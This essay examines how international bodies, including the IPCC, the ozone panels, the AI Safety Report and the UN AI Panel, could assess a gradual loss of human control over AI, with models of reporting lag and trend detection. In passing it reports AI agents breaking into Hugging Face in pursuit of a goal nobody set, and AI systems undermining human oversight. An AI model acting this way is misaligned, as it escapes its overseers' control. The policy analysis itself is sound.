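The people who compile international comparisons can also distort them. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 countries each year by how easy their regulations made it to run a business. Governments advertised good rankings to investors, and some set up teams to improve theirs. In 2020 the Bank suspended the report after finding irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. In September 2021 WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the Bank, reported that staff had changed China's data under pressure from senior leaders, keeping the country in 78th place instead of 85th. The Bank's chief executive at the time disputed the account of her role. The Bank ended *Doing Business* the same month.

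Honest changes of method also caused trouble. In 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, apologised to Chile, saying that its ranking had fallen over several years mainly because the Bank had changed what it measured. Chilean politicians had blamed one another's policies for the decline.

An index of human control would attract similar pressure. A country ranked 90th would look badly governed, and its government could find it easier to dispute definitions than to retrain its reviewers. *Business Ready*, the World Bank's replacement for *Doing Business*, has no overall ranking, combines experts' answers with surveys of firms, and publishes detailed data so that outsiders can recalculate the scores. A shared programme on AI could do all three from the start.

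Other defences that statisticians use would also work here. In 2014 the UN General Assembly endorsed principles under which statistical offices choose their methods on professional grounds and use individual data only for statistics. Announcing publication dates a year ahead makes it obvious when a minister delays a bad result. People who advise governments on how to improve a score should not help calculate it.

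The most useful check on reported figures may be a second source that someone else controls. Trade statisticians compare what Germany records as exports to Poland with what Poland records as imports from Germany, and investigate large gaps. For AI, an auditor could compare an agency's reports with its supplier's invoices. If a benefits office reported that software had processed 10,000 claims and the supplier had billed it for processing 400,000, the auditor would know to investigate, but would still have to read the files to find out who had made the decisions. Developers' sales by country could serve as a similar check on national surveys. They would also give a rough idea of AI use in countries that publish no data, though they would miss open-weight models that people run themselves.

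## How an international assessment reaches agreed findings

Suppose thirty countries publish how many planted errors their reviewers catch. Reviewers catch fewer than three years ago in eleven countries and more in nine, and the other ten have too little data to tell. Labour's share of income has fallen in some of the thirty and risen in others. Experts would have to work out what these figures mean taken together, in a way that governments could not easily dismiss if they disliked the answer.

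Climate scientists had a similar problem in the 1980s, when temperature records, ice cores and computer models did not all agree. In 1988 the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC to review the evidence, and 195 governments now belong to it. Most proposals for assessing AI start from the IPCC's procedure.

### The IPCC's procedure

Before experts write the report, they draft an outline, which the member governments amend and agree on. A government that asked for a chapter on sea level cannot easily object to it later, but governments can also keep a topic out. If an assessment of AI began this way, a government that had automated its ministries could object to a chapter on whether officials can still do the work by hand.

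Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists elected by governments, chooses among them. The Bureau chose 234 people from 66 countries for the 2021 volume on physical science. This spread makes it harder to dismiss a finding as the opinion of a few rich countries. However, the IPCC does not pay its authors, so it loses people who cannot give up the time.

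The authors review published work, which for the 2021 volume meant more than 14,000 references, and any reader can check a finding against the studies behind it. Because they do no research of their own, they cannot fill gaps in that work. If nobody had measured how many planted errors reviewers catch, an assessment of this kind could only report that the measurement was missing.

The IPCC also has a task force that writes methods for measuring emissions, which countries use when they report to the UN climate treaty. The simplest method multiplies an activity by a standard factor. A country that burns 10 billion litres of diesel a year, at about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide per litre, reports 27 million tonnes. These methods have made national figures comparable, although the IPCC does not measure any country's emissions itself. Neither of the two bodies that now assess AI has the job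 of writing equivalent methods, which would define what counts as one decision and when a person has made it.

Experts anywhere can then comment on the first draft, and experts and governments on the second. The 2021 volume received 78,007 comments, about 333 for each author. The authors have to consider every comment, and the IPCC publishes their replies. Critics who stayed silent during the review have less standing to object afterwards. Mistakes still get through. A 2007 volume included the claim, which had no sound source, that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, and the IPCC had to withdraw it in 2010.

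Authors also have to state how sure they are. They rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies as low, medium or high. They combine these ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. The terms let readers separate well-supported findings from weaker ones and follow a finding from one report to the next. But the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that many readers took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%.

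An assessment of slow loss of control would probably have very different levels of confidence in different steps of the argument, which a single verdict on "gradual disempowerment" would hide. It might have high confidence that reviewers in experiments often accept wrong advice from AI, because several trials agree. It might have medium confidence that professionals can lose skills by relying on AI, because the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies had conflicting results. It would have low confidence that governments listen to citizens less once they need less of their labour, because the main evidence is a disputed comparison with oil states.

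Finally, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can refuse wording that their chapters do not support. At the IPCC's 1995 meeting in Madrid, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a sentence that attributed warming to people, and delegates argued over adjectives before they agreed that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence. Once they had agreed, no government could easily disown the finding. By 2021 the same governments were approving IPCC text that called human influence unequivocal.

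Approval also gives each government a chance to remove what it dislikes. In 2014 delegates cut a summary's charts of emissions by country income group because some feared how climate negotiators would use them. The charts stayed in the full report, which governments accept without editing, but far fewer people read it.

### Two assessments of AI

In 2024, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues considered how to do this for AI in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. They doubted that any single institution could be quick, technically deep and politically accepted at once. They suggested a broad assessment under the UN and a narrower one, led by independent scientists, on the risks of advanced AI. Governments have ended up with roughly this arrangement.

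The narrower assessment is the AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in Britain in 2023 and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 30 governments and international organisations nominate experts to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what the report contains. Contributors to the latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), include researchers from the Alan Turing Institute in London, the University of California, Berkeley, and Concordia AI in Beijing. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, so the report depends heavily on the British government's support.

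The General Assembly created the broader body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The resolution calls for annual reports that are relevant to policy without prescribing it, and for shorter thematic briefs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the 40 members, and in February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint them for three years. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the other 74 member states abstained or did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

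Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and no other country has more than one. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other UN agencies. The panel says that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that its findings need no UN approval. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy, gave money or other support for the panel's first report.

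| | IPCC | AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to cover | Governments | The chair and writers | The Panel, within its resolution |
| Who chooses the experts | An elected Bureau, from nominations | The chair chooses writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes; the General Assembly appoints |
| Who comments on drafts | Experts, then governments as well | Advisers and invited reviewers | Members only, for the first report |
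| Fixed scale of confidence | Yes | No | No |
| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | The writers | The members, by "broad consensus" |

The Panel had about three months to write its first report, and held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. It did not consult a wider circle of experts until afterwards, and the lack of outside review seems to have left mistakes. For example, the executive summary gives the share of jobs that are new since 1945 as over 60%, without mentioning that the figure is for the United States alone. The economics chapter gives it as roughly 60% since 1940, and specifies the United States. A reviewer given a week would probably have caught these mistakes. They are minor, but a finding about lost control that some governments did not want to hear would have to withstand readers looking for exactly such errors.

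### What they have found about a slow loss

Two chapters of the 2026 AI Safety Report cover risks related to a slow loss of human control. The chapter on human autonomy cites early evidence, mostly about individuals, that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to trust its output too readily. The other chapter covers loss of control, which the report defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It concludes that current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant ways.

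Neither chapter covers the invented tax office, because its problem was larger than the habits of individual assessors and its software never escaped anybody's control. It fits better under what the 2025 edition called passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising oversight because the decisions are too fast or complex to follow or because they trust the system. But that edition concentrated on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight.

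The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the effects of AI on people, individually and collectively, among the areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It finds that nobody understands well how people's interactions with AI combine to affect civic participation or social cohesion. Existing evidence, it writes, "captures snapshots", such as engagement figures, documented harms and case studies, "but not the cumulative trajectory". A slow loss of control is by definition a cumulative trajectory, so this implies that nobody could yet detect one.

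The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* divides its findings into seven domains, and the economic chapter includes the scenario in which labour's share of income falls towards zero. The Panel also warns that governments that rely on taxing labour could lose revenue, that people may gradually lose their shared ability to tell truth from falsehood, and that the concentration of AI in a few firms could weaken democratic accountability. It does not consider whether these changes could drive one another, which is Kulveit and colleagues' central claim. The IPCC's working groups also miss links between their subjects, and the IPCC writes a synthesis report partly to connect their findings.

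The Panel does not plan a brief on the subject either. The topics it lists for future briefs include the environment, child safety, and whether governance instruments work. But it says it is ready to take on tasks that member states set, so governments could ask it to assess slow loss of control without creating another institution.

The Panel could not cover armies, because resolution 79/325 confines it to the non-military domain. This exclusion matters more for a slow loss of human control than for most risks. Kulveit and colleagues give rulers' need for soldiers as one of the main reasons states have to heed their people, and the Panel could not study what happens when autonomous weapons reduce that need.

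The Panel's first brief, in September 2026, covers the break-in at Hugging Face. It identifies three conditions that came together there: a goal the developers had not intended, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The Panel concludes that stopping the agents this time does not guarantee that people can keep more capable ones under control, and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. None of this applies to the tax office, where the software pursued only the office's own goals.

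Agreement between the AI Safety Report and the UN Panel is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second, and the Panel cites the AI Safety Report for several of its main points, including the difficulty of verifying developers' claims about safety. If both omitted slow loss of control, that could reflect one group's priorities rather than two independent judgments that it is unimportant.

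### Independence and political weight

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that governments ignore scientists who are too distant from them, while scientists lose credibility if governments are too closely involved. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity address both risks with layers of committees that define what governments may decide and what they must leave to the authors. The UN Panel has no such committees. Developing countries wanted at least a limited way for governments to give it guidance, but rich countries refused any channel for political influence. Governments then passed a vague resolution that left the Panel's working methods open.

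Oweke also doubts that the Panel is as independent as its founders intended. Four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. The head of the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, although member states had not wanted to hand it to that office. Including people from technology firms has a practical benefit, since those firms hold some of the best evidence on how people use AI, and a panel without anyone who has worked with such data would find it harder to judge. The IPCC also admits authors from industry, but it has a written policy on conflicts of interest and a committee to apply it. The UN Panel needs both if it is going to assess figures that its members' employers supply.

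Oweke's main concern is harder to answer. A government that took no part in a report can ignore it without consequence. Yet if the UN Panel needed consensus to approve its summary, the United States, which voted against creating the panel, could block any sentence. Approval doesn't guarantee commitment either. American delegates approved IPCC summaries for decades, and in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave.

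The Panel has some access to governments because it presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to all of them. Secretary-General Guterres also cited its first report in November 2026 as showing that safeguards lag behind capabilities, according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. But nothing obliges governments to respond to the Panel's findings, and that seems a bigger weakness than the lack of line-by-line approval.

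### Where people appear in the definition of AI

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to the Panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision dropped "human-defined" and allowed objectives to be explicit or implicit. The EU's AI Act kept that change but described systems as designed to operate with some autonomy, which at least implies a designer. The Panel's definition, "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", mentions neither objectives nor the people who build the systems.

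Salvaggio thinks the choice of definition matters because other bodies will copy it, and a policy that starts from a machine acting by itself will tend to overlook whoever built and deployed it. He attributes the choice partly to Bengio's concern with existential risk, which he thinks suits AI companies because it makes their products sound powerful.

The rest of the report answers some of this criticism. The Panel writes that AI's power to persuade is "engineered, not inevitable", and that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Salvaggio quotes its finding that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. There was also a reason to drop "human-defined" from the definition, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face pursued a goal that nobody had set for them. A definition limited to goals that people choose would describe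 them badly. The Panel also complains that assurance of safety depends largely on the companies' goodwill and wants outsiders to test their systems, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that the report advertises them.

The objection is stronger for a slow loss of control. In the tax office, managers bought the software, cut the time per case and left vacancies unfilled. A report that described these events as AI taking over the office would be accurate about the result but misleading about the cause. A government that read it might regulate the software when it should have kept the training college open. An assessment can avoid this by recording, alongside each indicator, who decided to delegate and who could reverse the decision.

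The Panel's definition is also looser than the OECD's, which is already too broad for surveys. Governments that want the Panel to interpret national figures will therefore need to supply a stricter definition.

### Whether consensus understates the danger

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues found that IPCC reports had underestimated several effects of warming and overestimated effects less often, although critics often accuse the IPCC of alarmism. They suggested that scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism were a cause, because scientists who value those norms are more reluctant to raise a false alarm than to miss a real danger.

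An assessment can understate a risk even when everyone involved acts in good faith, as the IPCC's sea level projections show. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in ice sheet flow, because the published models could not yet represent it. The report noted this omission, but many readers remembered only the range. The 2013 report included some of the ice flow, and its range for a similar period was 26 to 82 centimetres.

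The same thing could easily happen in an assessment of slow loss of control, where much less evidence has been published. If its authors found no study showing that citizens had lost influence over a government, they would have to write that there was no evidence of such a loss, and a minister could take this to mean that no influence had been lost.

Combining experts' estimates into a single figure can hide danger too. Suppose 30 of 40 experts put the chance that people will permanently lose control of their institutions this century at 1%, and the other ten put it at 30%. The median is 1%, and a cautious drafter might write "very unlikely". The mean is just over 8%. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should care more about the mean, and most of all about why ten experts disagree so sharply with the rest.

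Demanding unanimity would make the bias worse. If each of 40 members independently accepted a sound finding 95% of the time, all 40 would accept it only about 13% of the time. If only 36 had to accept it, it would pass 95% of the time. Real panels reach unanimity more often than this calculation suggests because members talk to one another and adjust the wording, which usually weakens the finding. The UN Panel avoids the problem by claiming only "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. But it does not record who disagreed about what, so readers cannot tell a finding that everyone accepted from one that barely passed.

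Consensus can also err towards alarm, as the IPCC's mistaken claim about Himalayan glaciers showed. Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to join such panels, which is roughly what Salvaggio suspects. Nobody can measure the direction of bias in an assessment that has not yet happened, so correcting for it would be guesswork, and publishing the spread of opinion is safer. The IPCC now does something similar for outcomes it considers unlikely but very damaging. In 2021 it wrote that it could not rule out a sea level rise of nearly two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high, and attached low confidence to the figure.

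The Panel's September brief takes a similar position on AI agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat the uncertainty about this as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

### The ozone panels

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments agreed to review their limits on ozone-destroying chemicals regularly in the light of expert assessments. Three panels now supply these assessments. One covers the atmosphere, one the effects on health and the environment, and one the technology and economics of doing without the chemicals.

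Governments do not edit these panels' summaries line by line. The assessments matter because the treaty requires governments to consider them and lets governments tighten existing limits without negotiating and ratifying a new agreement, which they have done several times. This resolves much of Oweke's dilemma, since the experts are free to write what they find and the political weight comes from governments' duty to respond. Governments could adopt such a duty for AI without giving anyone power over the text, for example by promising to reply in writing within a year to each of the UN Panel's main findings.

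AI has no equivalent of the panel on technology. That panel's members include engineers from firms that make or use the chemicals, and they could tell governments which refrigerators, sprays and solvents could work without the chemicals and at what cost. An equivalent panel for slow loss of control would look for ways to use AI that keep people in control, such as the tutoring software in Türkiye that gave hints instead of answers, and report how much slower or more expensive they are. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition drives the whole process, so governments probably need these figures on speed and cost most.

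The ozone treaty also shows why assessors need evidence that governments don't control. Countries must report how much of each chemical they produce and trade. By 2010 reported production of CFC-11, used to make insulating foam, was close to zero. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues used air measurements from remote stations to show that emissions had nevertheless risen by about a quarter after 2012. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public.

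Air sampling can detect a country's CFC-11 emissions without its permission, but it cannot show that a ministry has stopped reading its own files. The closest substitutes are tests that outsiders run themselves, such as planted errors and unannounced drills. These need the government's permission, so a country that wanted to hide a loss of control could refuse them.

Ozone was also an easier problem because a small number of firms made the chemicals, and some stood to profit from selling the replacements. The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. With AI, nearly every advantage to an employer comes from replacing human work, and no substitute offers the same advantages without replacing that work.

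### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017.

Guterres asked member states to develop within a year "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management", with independent and credible oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He did not propose a treaty. According to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the aim was to find common principles and methods that each country could adapt to its own system.

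Some of what the UN chief asked for would help to measure a slow loss of control. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) lists comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents. But the assessments he meant seem to be tests of AI systems. Two countries could get the same score on the same test of the same model, yet differ completely in whether their officials could still overrule it. Letting each country adapt the methods also brings back the problem statisticians have with national versions of a common questionnaire. The framework would need a core that countries agreed not to change, even if it held only three or four figures.

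Many countries could not yet supply even those. Mediafax reports that high-income countries have about 500 teams for responding to computer incidents and low-income countries have six. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action concentrates on this gap. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urges governments, firms, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of specialised AI chips. More capacity would let these countries inspect the AI systems they use, but it would probably also speed up adoption, so baseline figures would be worth collecting before the money arrives.

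Guterres came closest to the subject of a slow loss of control when he spoke about power. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he called AI the driver of "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" and said that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people. Kulveit and colleagues fear that power will eventually leave people altogether. The early stages of the two processes could look much alike, with governments less able to steer events and citizens less able to influence governments. An indicator of how much influence ordinary people keep would detect both.

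In a video message, French president Emmanuel Macron argued that countries should counter the competition that undermines voluntary limits by making access to their markets conditional on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. The condition resembles the ozone treaty's restrictions on trade with countries outside it. It would be a much stronger inducement than a framework without sanctions, but it would work only if the countries that adopted it bought enough AI for developers to care.

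Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will be in office for most of the year he gave governments. Guterres told reporters he would advise his successor to pay particular attention to controlling AI.

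## How long it takes, and whether a warning would come in time

The Times of Israel reported that Guterres asked governments to agree on a framework for managing AI's risks by about November 2027. International bodies have sometimes produced a first report within a year or two, but they have usually taken much longer to agree on statistics.

### How long similar work has taken

| Work | From | To | Time |
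|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC: founding to first report | 1988 | 1990 | About 2 years |
| IPCC: present cycle | July 2023 | Late 2029 (planned) | Over 6 years |
| UN Panel: resolution to appointment of members | 26 August 2025 | 12 February 2026 | 5½ months |
| UN Panel: appointment to preliminary report | 12 February 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 4½ months |
| UN Panel: preliminary report to first full report | 1 July 2026 | May 2027 (planned) | About 10 months |
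| Sustainable Development Goals: adoption to an agreed method for every indicator | September 2015 | 2020 | 4 to 5 years |
| National accounts: start of latest revision to adoption | 2020 | March 2025 | About 5 years |
| National accounts: adoption to use by most countries | March 2025 | 2029–30 (planned) | 4 to 5 years |

The IPCC dates come from its *Timeline* (2023) and, for the current cycle, its *AR7 Synthesis Report*. Minkara (2026) gives the UN Panel members' term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. In July the United Nations (2026) promised a first comprehensive report in 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans its next annual report for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

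The IPCC could finish its first report in two years because other people had already made the measurements. Charles Keeling began recording carbon dioxide above Hawaii in 1958, thirty years before the IPCC existed, and thermometer records went back much further. The UN Panel took ten months, more than half of which was spent choosing its members. An open call ran from late September to the end of October 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and three UN bodies then reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The members summarised research that others had published.

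The Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015 to cover poverty, health, the environment and much else, are a closer comparison because they required new statistics. In 2017 the General Assembly adopted a list of 232 indicators, over a third of which still had no agreed method of measurement. Statisticians dealt with the last of these in 2020, partly by replacing or deleting indicators nobody had managed to define. For nearly half the indicators, though, too few countries were collecting figures regularly.

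The national accounts, the shared rules by which countries calculate GDP, change more slowly. The UN Statistical Commission adopted the latest revision in March 2025 and hopes that most countries will apply it by 2029 or 2030. The revision classifies AI as a type of computer software and recommends reporting it separately. Countries that follow the recommendation can then report how much firms invest in AI, but AI will still count as capital, so the accounts will not have the separate category for AI's earnings that Kulveit and colleagues want.

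If governments began developing indicators of lost control in 2027 and worked at the pace of the Sustainable Development Goals, the methods would be ready in about 2032. Thirty countries that wanted only four indicators could probably go faster than the 193 that wanted 232 for the Goals, but they would have no long-term record like Keeling's carbon dioxide measurements to start from.

### Governments that cannot agree on a date

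The IPCC says its comprehensive reports come every five to seven years, but the most recent interval was longer. Eight years passed between the physical science volumes of 2013 and 2021, and nine between the synthesis reports of 2014 and 2023.

The IPCC's current assessment cycle may slip too. Governments have failed since early 2024 to agree on when to publish its three main volumes, and Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025) already called the dispute unprecedented. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions Ahead of Next Global Stocktake Process* (2026) counts the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa as the sixth failed attempt. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) reports that on 4 December governments agreed on a budget for 2027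 but put off the dates again.

Many rich countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three volumes out before the climate talks of November 2028, where governments will review progress towards the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time. Some of them export oil and may prefer a late report, but there is also a serious argument for delay, because scientists in poorer countries often cannot take time off for unpaid work on a report, or publish early enough for it to include their research. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, argues in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that a very quick process would not be inclusive. Paying for two delegates from each developing country instead of one could raise the cost of the cycle by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue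 work on reports despite deadlock*. The same article describes an open letter in which nearly 120 of the 664 authors warned that an assessment cannot serve its purpose if it appears after the decisions it should inform.

The UN Panel reports on a fixed date each year because it presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the Panel does not control this political calendar. The schedule also left the Panel little time to check its first report. But a fixed date would make it hard for a government that disliked the findings to postpone them for three years. Because human control may be lost quickly, a slightly rough report on time seems better than a polished one whose date is open to negotiation.

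### How old a published figure can be

Two delays determine how old a figure can get. The reporting lag, L, is the number of months from the date the data describe to the date of publication. The assessment cycle, C, is the number of months between full assessments. A figure is L months old when it is published and L + C months old just before the next report replaces it.

The damage this does depends on how fast the thing being measured is changing. Suppose a report finds that software decides 5% of cases without a person. It is more realistic to assume that the odds keep doubling than that the share does, because five doublings of the share would take it to 160%. The odds are the automated cases divided by the rest, so a 5% share has odds of 5 to 95. Five doublings of the odds take the share from 5% to 9.5%, 17%, 30%, 46% and then 63%, which is the S-shaped path that new technologies often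 follow.

If the odds double every T months, then just before the next report

true odds = published odds × 2^((L + C)/T)

With an annual report (C = 12), a lag of six months (L = 6) and a doubling time of four months, the odds have grown by 2^4.5, or about 22.6 times, in the 18 months since the data were collected. They are now 22.6 to 19, a share of 54%. If the odds double only every 24 months, they have grown about 1.7 times and the share is 8%.

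| Reports | Oldest figure | T = 4 months | T = 12 months | T = 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 3-month lag | 6 months | 13% | 7% | 6% |
| Annual, 6-month lag | 18 months | 54% | 13% | 8% |
| Every 6 years, 12-month lag | 84 months | Over 99% | 87% | 37% |

All nine results start from a published share of 5%. If assessments came out every year, an official relying on that figure would be roughly right if change were slow and badly wrong if it were fast. If they came out only as often as the IPCC's, she would be badly wrong in every case.

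The same calculation gives the time left to act. Suppose an office can no longer go back to manual work once software decides 80% of its cases. Rising from 5% to 80% takes 6.25 doublings of the odds, or 75 months if T is 12 months. If the share passes 5% just after a round of data collection, the public learns of it L + C months later. An annual report would then leave governments at least 57 months to act, while a report every six years could arrive nine months after the share reached 80%. If T is four months, an annual report might leave only seven months.

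In the invented tax office, software began accepting returns without review in the second year, and the training college closed about three years later, in the fifth. An annual report would have given the minister at least 18 months' warning before the closure, if the automation share alone had been enough to worry her.

Slow assessments need not do as much harm as they do in the model, because people other than the experts can publish figures. Climate negotiators do not have to wait for an IPCC report to find out last year's temperature, because weather agencies publish it every January. Assessing AI only every six years would do much less harm if statistical offices published the underlying figures every year, but at present they publish almost none of them.

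### What has been moving, and how fast

The right value of T for a loss of control is unknown. Several related quantities have changed at very different speeds in the past.

| Quantity | Change | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks that leading AI can complete | Estimate cited by the UN Panel | 4 to 7 months |
| Best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of knowledge | 8% to 45% in 16 months | 5 months (odds) |
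| EU firms using AI | 13.5% to 20%, 2024 to 2025 | 18 months (odds) |
| US firms using AI, by the Census Bureau's old question | 4.6% to 10%, early 2024 to September 2025 | 17 months (odds) |

The capability figures come from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the doubling times in the last three rows are calculated from the reported changes. AI capabilities have improved three or four times as fast as firms have adopted them, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption sets the pace.

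Control does not necessarily fall at the rate AI capability rises. The Panel separates the technology itself from access to it, adoption, diffusion and finally economic outcomes, and lists costs, uncertainty about returns and resistance to change among the things that slow adoption. If an office buys a model twice as capable but keeps its reviewers, its control may not change at all. Control could also keep falling for years after AI stopped improving. The tax office could have lost control using only the software it had bought by the fourth year, by letting staff retire.

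Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel criticises developers for assessing themselves but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, including the estimate of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling.

One data series comes closer to measuring control. If human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff kept falling at the rate seen in late 2025, they would halve about every six months, as fast as AI capability has been doubling. But much of that fall may reflect better software, and the data come from a single firm, which builds the tool its staff were using.

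An assessment can mix recent and outdated figures. The Panel's July 2026 report gives benchmark scores up to that spring, but its figure for teachers who use AI, around one third, is from 2024. If teachers took up AI as quickly as European firms did, the share would have been about 56% by the time the report came out. Such a report is more current on what AI can do than on how people use it, because test scores take days to collect and a survey of teachers takes a year or more.

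### How many readings make a trend

A difference between two readings may not reflect a real trend. Suppose two surveys a year apart put an automation share at 3.5% and then 5%, each with a margin of error of one percentage point. Taken at face value, the odds are doubling every 22 months. But the true shares could have been 2.5% and 6%, with the odds doubling every nine months, or 4.5% and 4%, a slight fall. Correcting an old figure with the delay model requires the doubling time, T, and two noisy readings hardly narrow it down.

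The first few extra readings quickly reduce the risk of mistaking chance for a real decline. If nothing is changing and each reading is independent, the chance that every reading is lower than the last is one in six with three readings, one in 24 with four, and one in 120 with five. A programme tracking ten indicators in each of thirty countries would have 300 series. After three annual readings, about 50 of them would have fallen steadily by luck alone, and journalists would find them. After four, there would still be about 12.

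The UN Panel's first members will probably write three annual reports before their term ends in February 2029. Even if countries had given them a full set of figures from the start, three reports would be too few to distinguish a gradual decline from random variation in any single country.

Smaller declines also take longer to detect. Suppose an office's reviewers catch 90% of planted errors, and the rate then drops by two percentage points a year. If inspectors plant 100 errors a year, they will need about seven yearly readings to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the trend, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. By then the rate will be down to 78%. With 400 planted errors a year, four or five readings are enough. Planting more errors therefore gives an earlier warning, and for most offices it costs little.

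These calculations assume that errors are independent from one year to the next. In practice, a recession, a hiring freeze or a change of supplier can push a figure in one direction for several years, which makes a steady run of falls more likely to occur by chance. Pooling data from several countries helps only partly. If thirty countries' catch rates all fell a little in the same year, that would be far stronger evidence than a fall in one country, unless all thirty had just bought the same new software.

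### A series that nobody has started

A first measurement shows a level but not a trend. Suppose a country first tests its reviewers with planted errors in 2028, and they catch 60%. The rate might have fallen from 90% four years earlier, or it might always have been about 60%, with or without AI. Some people would demand action and others would say nothing had changed, but the figure would not show who was right.

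Only some indicators of human control can be reconstructed for past years. Old case files often record who signed a decision and when, so an office that kept them could work out its automation share for those years. It could also give staff a batch of archived cases to decide by hand. But nobody can now test whether staff in 2023 would have caught a planted error, whether officials understood new laws before they had AI to explain them, or how long a ministry could have run without AI.

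Some existing records, such as the detailed files in the European database of moderation decisions and the logs required by the AI Act, may be deleted within months. A national archive could copy them now at little cost, even before anyone has agreed what to calculate from them.

Delay also shrinks the comparison group. A study of how AI affects reviewers needs some offices that have not adopted it, and at the rate in the table above there will be fewer of them each year. This is the best argument for collecting imperfect figures early. An office that waits for a perfect definition will have no early figures, while one that starts with a poor definition can later run it alongside a better one for a year and link the two series.

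### Shortening the delay

Climate scientists have partly solved the same ageing problem. In 2023 Piers Forster and colleagues began publishing *Indicators of Global Climate Change*, a series of papers that recalculate a few of the IPCC's headline figures every year, using the IPCC's methods as far as they can. The papers come out around June and cover the previous calendar year, so L is about six months and C is 12 months.

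The IPCC's 2021 volume estimated that from the start of 2020 people could emit another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep an even chance of holding warming to 1.5°C. Forster and colleagues put the figure at 250 billion tonnes from the start of 2023. Roughly half of the difference came from emissions in between, and the rest from newer data and methods. An official who relied only on the 2021 volume would have worked with twice the updated estimate, and the next full assessment was still years away.

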